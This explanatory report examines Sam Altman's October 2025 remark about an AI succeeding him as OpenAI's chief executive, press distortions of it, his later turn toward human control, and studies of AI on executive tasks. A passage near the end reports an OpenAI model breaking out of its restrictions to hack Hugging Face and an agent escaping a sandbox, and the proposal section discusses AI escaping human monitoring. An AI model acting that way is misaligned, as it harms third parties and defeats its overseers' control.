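# Sam Altman on an AI replacing him as head of OpenAI

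## What did Altman say about an AI running OpenAI, and when?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On 17 October 2025, in an interview before an audience in Berkeley, California, he said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, interviewed him for his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, which released the episode on 5 November 2025. The episode's page gives both dates (Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

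Altman and Cowen spoke at the Progress Conference, a yearly meeting for people who study or promote technological and economic progress. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* listed both men among the keynote speakers, and the institute later counted more than 350 people at the event. Founders, investors and policy people made up much of the audience, which was receptive to bold ideas, and rebuilding organisations around AI was a common topic both on and off stage. The two men had also talked before. Their first recorded conversation, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, dates from January 2019.

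### OpenAI, its chief executive and its board

A chief executive runs a company and answers to its board of directors, which appoints, oversees and can dismiss them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit also controls the business. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025, eleven days after the interview and eight days before its release, the company announced a new structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Altman sat on both boards.

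The decision to replace Altman with an AI would belong to OpenAI's board. Altman talked on stage as if he could hand over the job himself, and neither he nor Cowen mentioned the board when they discussed the idea. The board pushed him out in November 2023 after a review found that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. He was back within days.

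They also left most of their terms undefined. An AI chief executive would be an AI system that makes a company's main decisions, whether or not it holds the title. It would presumably work as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email, code or payments. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of that work better than the best people.

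When Altman talked about his own replacement, he didn't use the terms AGI or superintelligence. His test was whether an AI could do "a much better job of running OpenAI than me". People define the two terms differently. In *Inside the Minds Building the Future*, one attendee, hashcollision, defined AGI as AI at the level of top human experts working remotely at a computer, and superintelligence as AI far above the level of a group of a hundred or more people.

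### The exchange, step by step

The subject came up during a discussion of office software, according to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman complained that Slack, the messaging program OpenAI's staff use in place of email, created a lot of fake work. He expected a better replacement in which each employee would have an AI agent, and the agents would settle most matters among themselves and pass the rest up to the humans. Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from having such a system in-house. Altman said "very far," but he attributed this to a lack of effort and thought the models themselves were fairly close.

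Cowen then turned to GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. He asked how to rebuild a whole organisation around such a model, rather than follow the usual approach of giving it to the best staff as an add-on. Altman answered that he had thought about this more for companies than for scientific laboratories. He said he was very interested in organisations he had met that were setting out to adopt AI and let it do the work. He then made the remark about shame that reached the headlines. He was answering a question about how to design an organisation, and nobody had asked him about his successor.

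Cowen suggested that Altman meant only parts of the company. "No, the whole thing," Altman said. Cowen called that very ambitious and offered the finance department as a more modest case. Altman then softened the timing slightly, saying that AI should "eventually" get to the whole company. He described a "thought experiment" in which he imagines an AI that runs OpenAI much better than he does, which he said "clearly will happen someday", and asks what would have to happen first, what stands in the way, and how to speed things up. He said he had found this very useful for deciding how to design the organisation over time, and he thought the head of a science lab should try it too.

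This is ordinary backward planning, in which a company pictures the end state, lists what is missing, and starts working on it now. The exercise can be useful even if the prediction behind it doesn't come true. For example, if an AI chief executive would need a written record of why the company made its past decisions, the company has a reason to start keeping one, and that record will be worth having even if a person always stays in charge.

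Cowen then asked how long it would be before AIs ran 85 percent of a division of OpenAI. Altman checked that any single division would count, and Cowen ruled out a tiny, insignificant one. "Some small single-digit number of years, not very far," Altman said. He immediately asked when Cowen thought he could tell an AI chief executive to take over.

Cowen replied that the job was tricky because its public side was becoming more and more important. Altman answered that if he could pretend to be a politician, which he did not count among his natural strengths, an AI could too. He also raised the possibility that he would stay on for public appearances while the AI handled "actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do". That is much less than "the whole thing". A person would keep the title and deal with the press, governments and customers, while an AI chose the company's course.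 The AI would still in effect be the chief executive, because it would make the main decisions, but outsiders might find it hard to tell.

Cowen did not give a date for that, but he predicted that in about two and a half years, or by the spring of 2028, there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs. He had once expected this within a year. He said he had not become more pessimistic about the AI, but perhaps he had about the humans. When Cowen asked for his forecast, Altman agreed on all counts and added that the AI could do it sooner. Altman also thought it would be good for society.

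Altman thought a lack of trust would delay putting an AI in charge. People trust other people far more than they trust an AI, he said, "even if they shouldn't". He gave the example of patients who still want a human doctor when the AI doctor may be better. He said "maybe the AI is pretty good pretty soon" at making the decisions, but he thought that society and the people inside a company might take much longer to get comfortable with the idea.

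Cowen then asked whether Altman looked for signs that a clever job candidate would resist AI. Altman said he did, and that he asks candidates how they use AI now. Using it only as a better search engine earns a "yellow flag", which does not rule a candidate out, while having thought seriously about what their working day will look like in three years earns a green one.

### What he predicted, and how firmly

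These remarks contain several claims of different strength, and most of the later confusion comes from running them together.

The famous sentence states an ambition. Altman thinks that if some big company is going to put an AI in charge, a company that builds AI ought to do it first. He compared OpenAI with other companies but did not say when any of them would do it. He also did not say how large a "big company" has to be, so it is unclear whether a small firm that put an AI in charge first would count as having beaten OpenAI.

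Altman predicted that an AI will one day run OpenAI better than he does, and the word "clearly" makes the prediction a confident one. But "someday" sets no deadline, so the passing of time cannot prove it wrong. The prediction is also only about ability. Even if an AI became better at the job than any person, the board could still prefer a person for the reasons of trust that Altman gave a minute later.

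Only the prediction about a division comes with anything like a date. If a small single-digit number means two, three or four years, the period ends between late 2027 and late 2029, so it is not over as of December 2026. The prediction will be hard to judge because neither Cowen, who gave the figure of 85 percent, nor Altman said what it was a percentage of. If it refers to tasks, a division could meet the test while a human manager still made every important decision. A software group whose agents write most of the code might qualify. The test would be much harder to meet if the figure refers to decisions. Cowen's other wording, "mostly run by the AIs", does not make clear which is meant.

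Altman supported his claim about trust with little more than the example of the doctor. The claim also seems to conflict with what he said later in the same interview, when Cowen asked whether Americans had enough trust to treat AI companies the way they treat doctors, lawyers and therapists. Altman answered, "By revealed preference, yes," meaning that people show their trust by what they already tell ChatGPT. Both statements can be true, since a person may be happy to confide in an AI but unwilling to work for one, though Altman did not make that distinction on stage.

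Cowen forecasts a billion-dollar company with two or three human bosses, where AI does the work that employees would otherwise do. Altman's idea instead removes the human boss and leaves open what happens to the employees. The two could happen together or separately, so agreeing with Cowen's forecast does not amount to predicting an AI chief executive. Altman's reply that AI could do "it" sooner is ambiguous, since he may have meant the tiny companies or the decision-making he had just asked about. The first reading fits the order of the conversation better. He did not name a year for an AI chief executive on either reading.

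Elsewhere in the interview, Cowen asked what OpenAI's top management needed to understand about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to do business there, and how it learned this. Altman said the company brought in experts and talked to the US government a lot. He did not think GPT-6, OpenAI's next big model, could teach such intangible things instead, and said it would be "very unexpected" if he found he no longer needed the experts. Judging foreign partners is a normal part of running a company the size of OpenAI, so although Altman wanted to be first with an AI chief executive, he did not expect GPT-6 to supply one of the things the job requires.

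### What the headlines added and lost

*My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, a post on Cowen's blog, includes an excerpt that runs from the question about GPT-6 to Altman's question about when an AI could take over. The excerpt ends just before the remarks about the public role and about trust, so anyone who read only the excerpt saw the ambition without the qualifications that followed.

The news stories changed Altman's wording more. Business Insider's version, which Briefly's *Sam Altman says he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first* condensed, turned "shame on me" into "ashamed". People say "shame on me" to accept blame in advance, often half in jest, whereas "ashamed" names a feeling and makes a boast about OpenAI's ambitions look like a confession. Thubron also used "ashamed" in *Sam Altman says he wants an AI to replace him*, written for the technology site TechSpot,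 and went further by writing that Altman had "confessed his wish" to have an AI take over his role.

The word "wants" in the headline is partly fair, because Altman did ask how to speed the change up and did call this kind of AI-run company a good thing for society. But the word leaves out that he presented the idea as a tool for designing OpenAI, and that he wanted OpenAI to be first if it happened. A reader of the headline would more likely think he was trying to leave.

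Both stories also said that Altman has a farm where he used to drive tractors, and Thubron wrote that he meant to spend most of his time there once an AI had his job. These details came not from the conversation with Cowen but from a separate interview that October with Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer. Combining the two interviews made it sound as if Altman was planning his retirement.

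In one sentence, the press made the claim bigger and the deadline looser. The most substantive change was "a major department." Cowen had asked about a division that was not tiny, which could include many that nobody would call major. The press also dropped the 85 percent figure, which had left some of the work to humans, and described an AI able to run the department outright. It also dropped "small" from "small single-digit number of years," so the deadline could be as long as nine years.

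Other writers attached the deadline to a different claim. Storyboard18, an Indian business site, applied the single-digit years to when an AI could lead OpenAI, for which Altman had said only "someday". The headline of Landymore's *Sam Altman Says That in a Few Years, a Whole Company Could* has the same error. But the article includes the 85 percent, the idea that Altman might stay on as the public face, and the point about trust, so its readers could have worked out which claim Altman had dated.

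eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), published the day after the episode, was probably the early report closest to what Altman said. It kept the phrase "thought experiment", tied the timescale to a single division and gave the trust remarks their own paragraph. Like Thubron and Briefly, eWeek quoted Altman as saying "much, much better job", where the transcript has one "much". The transcriber may simply have removed the repetition, as transcribers often do.

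Thubron's article also wrongly describes AGI as an AI vastly smarter than humans, which most people in the field call superintelligence. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters here because an AI could be far less capable than that and still run OpenAI better than Altman.

### Why some copies carry 2026 dates

The remark has since appeared with 2026 dates, apparently for two reasons. The first is that copies of the TechSpot article circulate with the date someone saved the page, and the text itself gives no date. But Thubron wrote in the article that Altman had spoken to Döpfner "last month". That interview took place in October 2025, so the article dates from November 2025.

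The other cause is that the quotation became news again. In July 2026, Altman said on another podcast, Invest Like the Best, that people do not really want an AI chief executive, and The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* quoted his earlier statement alongside the new one. Like many reports, The Next Web dated the earlier statement to November because the episode came out then. Altman had made it on 17 October 2025, and the years in his prediction about a division are counted from that date.

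## Has Altman changed his mind since?

For about four months after the interview with Cowen, Altman stood by the idea of an AI chief executive and took it further. Then his tone changed. In June 2026 he wrote that people should keep setting the direction. In July he said the world did not want an AI in the job, and in November he spoke out against a general handover of decisions from people to AI systems. Throughout, he still expected AI to become capable of the work.

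### The succession plan

Altman told Döpfner in October 2025 that an AI would one day run OpenAI much better than he could. Business Chief's *Why Sam Altman Thinks AI Will Replace the CEO* quotes him as adding that he would be "nothing but enthusiastic the day that happens". In a Forbes profile, which other outlets picked up at the start of February 2026, he turned this prediction into a succession plan. Agarwal reported in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (2026) that Altman ultimately wants to hand leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. He reasoned that if the goal is AI good enough to run companies, OpenAI should not exempt itself. He said he would not obstruct the change and "should be the most willing to do that".

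This went further than the thought experiment he had described to Cowen, because a succession plan is for choosing the next leader. But he didn't give a date or say what standard the AI would have to meet, and the appointment would be up to OpenAI's board anyway. He also told Forbes that he had mostly done what he set out to do and felt he was "playing for bonus points", which makes his offer to give up the job easier to believe.

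Later that month, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he predicted that superintelligence would eventually run a large company better than any human executive, "certainly me" included. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, also quotes his forecast that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". Altman added that by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do.

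Angelo and Business Chief both combined the two statements and concluded that an AI could soon outdo chief executives. But Altman's estimate of a couple of years was for early versions of superintelligence, and he did not say that an early version would already be good enough to run a major company. Still, he had strengthened his claim by comparing the AI with every executive, when in October he had compared it only with himself.

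He also kept talking about companies run by people. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he could envision one or five people running an entire company and now expected this within the next few years. That is close to Cowen's forecast on stage.

### What he learned from his inbox

On 26 May, Altman told Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on the economy. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong", though he thought the losses might still come. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes an experiment that helped change his mind, in which he let an AI answer his Slack messages and email for a while, then went back to answering them himself.

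"We really do care about our interactions with people," Altman told Comyn. He could not imagine handing this part of his work to an AI any time soon, and he said the experience had changed his view of jobs in general.

In this experiment, Altman took a first step towards the replacement for Slack that he had described to Cowen, then reversed it. He said he did so because people care whom they are dealing with. Better writing from the AI would not change that. This is one person's experience with one kind of task, and answering messages is very different from choosing a company's strategy. But the remark deserves more weight than his October example of patients and doctors, because he had tried this himself.

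Two weeks later, on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote, calling such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They thought that as AI improves, people matter more for setting direction, making trade-offs and applying judgment. They expected deciding "what is worth doing" to remain a key role for people in the long term.

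The June plan gives the decisions to people, which is hard to reconcile with October, when Altman imagined leaving them to an AI. The plan is about work and society in general and does not mention chief executives, so Altman could say that a single company is an exception. But setting direction and making trade-offs is a fair description of a chief executive's job.

In the same document, Altman and Pachocki also describe OpenAI's plans for an automated AI researcher, a system that does the work of a human AI researcher, cautiously. In 2025, eWeek had described the aim as fully automating such researchers by 2028. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of the research alongside OpenAI's staff.

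### "They don't really want an AI CEO"

In late July, Altman said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that people "don't really want an AI CEO" and that "the world wants to know about the person that's going to be responsible" for a company's decisions. The Next Web also quotes him as saying that he would "rather engage with a person than engage with an AI" for almost everything. He compared this with wanting to know about a novel's author.

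In October he had attributed the resistance to a lack of trust, which an AI could overcome with a good enough record. In July he said people want to know who is responsible, and a good record does not meet that demand. Even if a company's AI had never made a bad decision, customers might still want a person to be responsible for what it decides next.

In the same interview, he also conceded that the world might need a new word for a kind of judgment that people are very good at and that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with". The Next Web found this striking from someone who had recently wanted to hand his job to a machine. But Altman had already expressed a similar doubt in October, when he questioned whether GPT-6 could replace the experts who advised OpenAI on the Gulf states.

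He had not become gloomy about AI's progress either. In the same interview he called AGI "very close" and said that GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's models, was near the threshold, according to 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s article for a Chinese financial news site, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Both views can be right, because AGI only has to cover most intellectual work, and the rest could include the judgment a chief executive needs most.

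In a commentary, the South African technology site Stuff (2026) interpreted Altman's position in August as being that AI can do everything a chief executive does, including forming a vision and making strategic decisions, while the public sees only a human. That describes the arrangement he suggested in October, with himself as the public face, but it leaves out what he said in July about judgment. The arrangement also fits badly with the public's desire, as he now described it, to know who is responsible for a decision. People who want to know that would probably feel cheated if they learned that the human chief executive had not made the decision.

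### From one company to the whole future

From August, Altman talked less about who should run a company and more about who should control the future. He gave a long interview to the podcaster David Senra, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) dates to 23 August in *Sam Altman最新访谈：AI瓶颈正从模型智能转向人类行为惯性* (2026). The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised the conversation, quotes him as rejecting any plan, motivated by distrust or dislike of people, to "gradually hand over control to an AI model". He warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control, or that a single company, model or person could gather too much power. He also mocked AI companies that promise the public cures and comfort in exchange for making all the decisions, comparing them to "benevolent dictators".

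Altman wanted an adviser for himself. He described an agent that would know more about his situation than any human could, read tens of thousands of pages in seconds, and advise him on important decisions. Such an adviser might shape most of his decisions, but he would still make them himself.

He also admitted that he still worked through his email by hand, although he had Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. He had told Comyn that he did this because people value contact with people, but he told Senra it was an inconsistency that came from using computers in one way for 20 years. If habit is what holds people back, they will come round to an AI chief executive as new products replace the old ones, but they may never do so if they value the human contact itself.

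On 25 August, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that Altman worried a few powerful players would control AI. But his expectations for the technology kept rising. At a G20 innovation summit on 2 September, he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be sobering for everybody. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he thought safety should set the company's pace, regardless of business pressure.

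By the end of September, Altman was delegating again. OpenAI had launched Dots, AI agents that run all the time, and he said his own Dot now sorted the problems that used to fill his early mornings and showed him only the urgent ones. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Sam Altman* lists the interview. He was promoting a product, so his enthusiasm proves little. But having the agent sort and filter while Altman deals with the people fits what he had told Comyn.

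Altman's language on human control became stronger during the autumn. He told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) quoted him on 4 November as saying, "People should always be in control of the future."

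Two weeks later, on 18 November, he appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. He said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly claim that a gradual handover to AI either will or should happen. He and Brockman agreed that this was a "terrible idea", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Сизов (Sizov) (2026), in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*, gives the longest version of the remark, in Ukrainian. In it, the handover would make AI the main decision-maker in every major industry and institution. Altman wanted to prevent both an accidental and a deliberate handover, and he said that he and Brockman differed only over the risks and how to deal with them.

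### The proposal of 30 November

At the end of the month, Altman and Brockman turned the principle into a proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It starts from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

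*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

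The post does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if they didn't. The measure, perplexity, also has weaknesses. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between companies, and that it misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair as the post stands, because a limit cannot constrain any company until it has a number.

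Altman's proposal would restrain superintelligence, which he had said in New Delhi would do his job better than any executive. The limits would not rule out an AI chief executive, however, because they concern how far AI may surpass people. An AI would need to be only somewhat better than Altman to pass the test he set in October.

Monitoring could be the greater obstacle. Altman argues in the post that even an AI that fully shared human aims might escape human control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a board of directors could not follow an AI chief executive's reasons, it could not tell whether a decision was brilliant or disastrous in time to stop it. Altman's argument therefore implies that OpenAI's board should prefer an AI that is slightly better than a human chief executive to one that is vastly better.

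### Is it a reversal?

Altman said in October that OpenAI should be first, and in July that people do not want an AI in charge. Someone can believe both, though The Next Web treated the July remark as the opposite of the October one. To see what changed, it helps to ask separately whether AI could do the job, whether people would accept it, and whether it should happen.

| When and where | Could AI do the job? | Would people accept it? | Should it happen? |
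|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Cowen and Döpfner | Clearly, someday | Perhaps long after the AI is ready | Yes, and at OpenAI first |
| February 2026, Forbes and New Delhi | Yes, at some stage of superintelligence | Not discussed | Yes, and he should be the most willing |
| May, Comyn | Not discussed | People value contact with people | Not discussed |
| June, with Pachocki | Not discussed | Not discussed | People should set the direction |
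| July, Invest Like the Best | AGI is very close, but AIs struggle with some judgment | No, people want a responsible person | Not discussed |
| August, Senra | An agent could advise on big decisions | Habit slows people down | No gradual handover of control |
| November, DealBook and the proposal | AI could go vastly beyond people | Not discussed | No general handover, and limits on AI |

Altman's view of AI's ability has barely changed. His remark about judgment was about the AI systems of July 2026, so it doesn't contradict what he said about "someday". Within six weeks of that remark, he was promising far more capable models. His November proposal would make little sense if he had stopped expecting AI to overtake people.

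Altman has partly changed his mind about people's resistance to an AI chief executive. He already expected it in October, but he described it then as a delay and something of a mistake. By July he was describing it as a preference that he shared and thought reasonable, though he did not say it would last forever.

Altman's position has changed most on whether an AI should replace him. In October he called AI-run companies good for society, and in February he put himself forward as the person most willing to step aside. By June he was calling full automation dangerous. He could reply that the idea he considered terrible was putting AI in charge of every major industry and institution. He could add that an AI running one company, under a human board that can dismiss it, does not take the future out of people's hands.

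That defence works for a single company, but Altman wanted OpenAI to be the *first* big company with an AI chief executive, which implies that others would follow. If most big companies did, AI would be making the main decisions in most major industries, which is the outcome he warned about at the DealBook Summit, even though each board had made a sensible choice for its own company. To hold both positions, he would have to say how many companies could do this before it became a handover, or what powers the human boards would need to keep, and in November he did neither.

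Altman has changed his mind on this question, or at least changed what he is willing to say. He has not, in any of these later statements, withdrawn the plan he gave Forbes.

### Convenience or experience

There are reasons to doubt that the July remark was sincere. The Next Web asked whether it showed "conviction or convenience", and pointed out that a message about irreplaceable humans suits a man who sells the most aggressive vision of AI in the industry. OpenAI also had a public image to repair. Lichtenberg reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) that Altman was already addressing the public's growing scepticism about AI in March, at a summit held by the investment company BlackRock.

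OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Rogelberg mentioned this alongside Altman's change of mind about jobs, and noted that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had softened his warnings in the same month while his company also prepared to go public. A company seeking investors has good reason not to tell them that its chief executive plans to hand his job to an AI.

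The share sale explains Altman's caution in the spring better than his caution in the autumn. By the end of September he was saying it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, according to CEOInterviews.AI, and on 5 October Fortune's *Sam Altman*, the magazine's page of stories about him, carried a headline about OpenAI's delayed share offering. If the sale had been the main reason for his caution, he should have become less cautious as it grew more distant, but he became more emphatic. However, OpenAI had not given up on going public and still wanted the trust of governments and customers, so convenience may still have been a motive.

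Some of what he said was also inconvenient for a company that sells AI for office work, such as that AI struggles with judgment and that he took back his own email from it. The jobs data also supported him. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in the length of unemployment among the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. The picture was mixed, because layoffs at technology companies had passed 115,000 by May and several of the companies blamed AI, but this was still far from the losses he had predicted. He admitted to Senra that he had made a similar error about software companies, which he had expected AI to upend soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He had underestimated how slowly businesses and people change their ways, as 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports.

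Experience of this kind can explain why Altman now expects more resistance, but not why he came to see a handover as dangerous. OpenAI's own accidents are a likelier cause of his change of view in the autumn. One of its models broke out of its restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brockman said that OpenAI then temporarily moved a quarter of the engineers on its production systems to safety work, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026). In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

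Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found the performance close to satire, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. The proposal would also help OpenAI, because shared limits would hold back its rivals too. Still, OpenAI gave something up by pausing training and moving engineers off new features, so these actions are better evidence of a real change than anything Altman said on stage. They show that OpenAI's leaders had come to take the loss of control seriously. They do not show what Altman now thinks about his own successor, which he could clarify by saying whether the plan he gave Forbes still stands.

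## What does a chief executive do, and which parts of the job can AI do?

Altman's test in October 2025 was whether an AI could run OpenAI much better than he does. The job has at least six parts: finding out what is happening, setting strategy and dividing up the money, choosing and managing people, negotiating, speaking for the company, and answering for the results. AI is already good at much of the work of finding out what is happening, and it can forecast some business results better than managers can. Its record on strategy is mixed. We have much less evidence about the parts that involve dealing with people, which take up most of a chief executive's week.

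### How chief executives spend their time

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tracked 27 chief executives between 2006 and 2018. All had attended Harvard's workshop for new chief executives, and their companies' revenue averaged $13.1 billion a year, according to *How CEOs manage time* in Becker's Hospital Review. The executives' assistants recorded what their bosses did in 15-minute blocks, 24 hours a day, for three months.

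MGMA, an American association for people who run medical practices, reports that the chief executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and had 37 meetings, which took up 72% of their working time. They spent 61% of that time face to face with other people, 24% on electronic communication, and 15% on phone calls, reading and letters. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they spent a quarter of their time reviewing parts of the business, a quarter on people and relationships, 21% on strategy, and 16% on structure and culture. Most of the meetings were internal. BloombergQuint reports that 55% of meeting time was spent with senior executives, 3% with customers and 1% with suppliers. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules* (Moore, 2018) reports that the chief executives spent only 43% of their time on their own priorities and 36% reacting to events.

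Twenty-seven people from one Harvard workshop are a narrow sample. For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. They phoned each chief executive or an assistant every day for a week and recorded 42,233 activities. These firms were far smaller, with a median of 300 employees, but the result was similar: the chief executives spent 70% of their time interacting with others and the rest on supporting work, such as travel and preparing for meetings.

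The researchers then used a machine-learning algorithm, which found two patterns in the diaries. "Managers" mostly met one person at a time, often from production or a supplier. "Leaders" brought together several people from different functions, especially other senior executives. Most chief executives fell between the two, so each received a score for where they fell. A score one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) closer to the leader end was associated with 7% higher sales, after accounting for the firm's staff and capital.

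A firm's performance before an appointment did not predict whether it would get a leader or a manager. Productivity rose only after a leader arrived, and the difference took three years to appear. This makes it more likely that the chief executive caused some of the gain, rather than that better companies simply attract or need leaders. Bandiera and colleagues warn, however, that the leader's behaviour may work only for people with traits that diaries don't record, such as charisma. Some firms also do better with a manager, and the researchers estimate that 17% of firms had the wrong type of chief executive.

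These diaries are a poor guide to how an AI would spend its time. Many of those 37 meetings may exist because information has to reach one person, who can be in only one room at a time. An AI could take reports from every department at once. It would still have to get departments with different interests to work together, which the leaders in the study seem to have done well.

### Finding out what is happening

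AI agents can already do much of the reading and analysis that a chief executive relies on. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2026) tested models on office tasks from 44 occupations, including administrative services managers and financial staff. The tasks were based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compared each model's work with an expert's, and in updated results the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. Models have improved since then. By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an independent ranking on the same tasks. That ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of people they now are.

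GDPval gives the model a clear assignment and the files it needs. The model gets only one attempt, as The Decoder pointed out, while real work involves review and revision. A chief executive often has to notice a problem before anyone writes an assignment.

In IESE Insight's *Time check*, an interview with a Spanish business school, Nohria said that if someone seems unhappy on leaving a meeting, the chief executive should walk by that person's office and ask whether everything is fine. An AI with access to the meeting might notice the same thing and could follow up with everyone who attended, but it is less clear that an unhappy employee would tell it the truth.

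Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, may also struggle with the information a chief executive uses. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that they excel at a strategic task to the extent that it depends on well-established, widely available knowledge. Much of what a chief executive knows about a company is neither well established nor widely available.

### Setting strategy and dividing the money

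The idea of a machine doing this part of the job predates the modern computer. In 1943, Alan Turing told Claude Shannon over lunch that he only wanted to build "a mediocre brain", something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. The machine would take in facts about prices and output whether to buy or sell. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) retell the story in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, which also quotes Altman's thought experiment about his own replacement.

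The researchers ran a forecasting contest on 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Because the projects were still open, neither people nor models could know the results. Each model compared every pair of projects twice and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same comparisons to 346 managers, and three investors with business degrees also ranked the projects. They measured how closely each ranking matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing. The people scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human.

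This is strong evidence about one skill, and much better models have come out since. But the contestants only had to predict how much money other people would give. They did not have to think of the projects, choose what counted as success, or make them work.

In the contest, teams of people and AI also did no better than the best model alone. That raises doubts about the arrangement Altman described in August, in which an AI advises him and he decides. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a separate experiment by Kanis and colleagues, in which people who used a language model considered more aspects of a problem but in less depth, and their forecasts did not improve. For questions like these, a chief executive who overrules the AI might make the decision worse.

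*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested decisions instead of predictions. In the study, 34 models played Back Bay Battery, a simulation used in business-school courses. The player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. The game lasts eight periods, and early choices limit later ones. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

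Some models from early 2025, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the average of 249 business students. Frontier models from later that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below it. They made high profits but invested too much in the old technology and too little in the new one. Since earlier and lighter models had done better, this weakness looks more like a product of the newer models' training than a limit on what AI can do. The result also depends on the company's goals, since a board that cared only about profit over those eight periods might have been happy with GPT-5.

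Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, found similar caution. In their test, a model acts as a chief executive who must move money between business units after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. In one case, the company had 8.2 months of cash and a promising unit in a growing market. The finance chief warned about debt, and the marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of the money at once. The two best models moved 12–14% and left the rest for later. Two others moved only 6–7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice and moved 21%, more than the company could safely handle.

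Across 13 scenarios and five models, only five of the 65 plans broke a hard rule, but 21 were too timid for the company's situation. A plan can therefore follow every rule and still be bad. The models were small or old, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Each model also played the advisers, so no adviser could argue back. Nobody gave the scenarios to human executives, who might have been timid as well.

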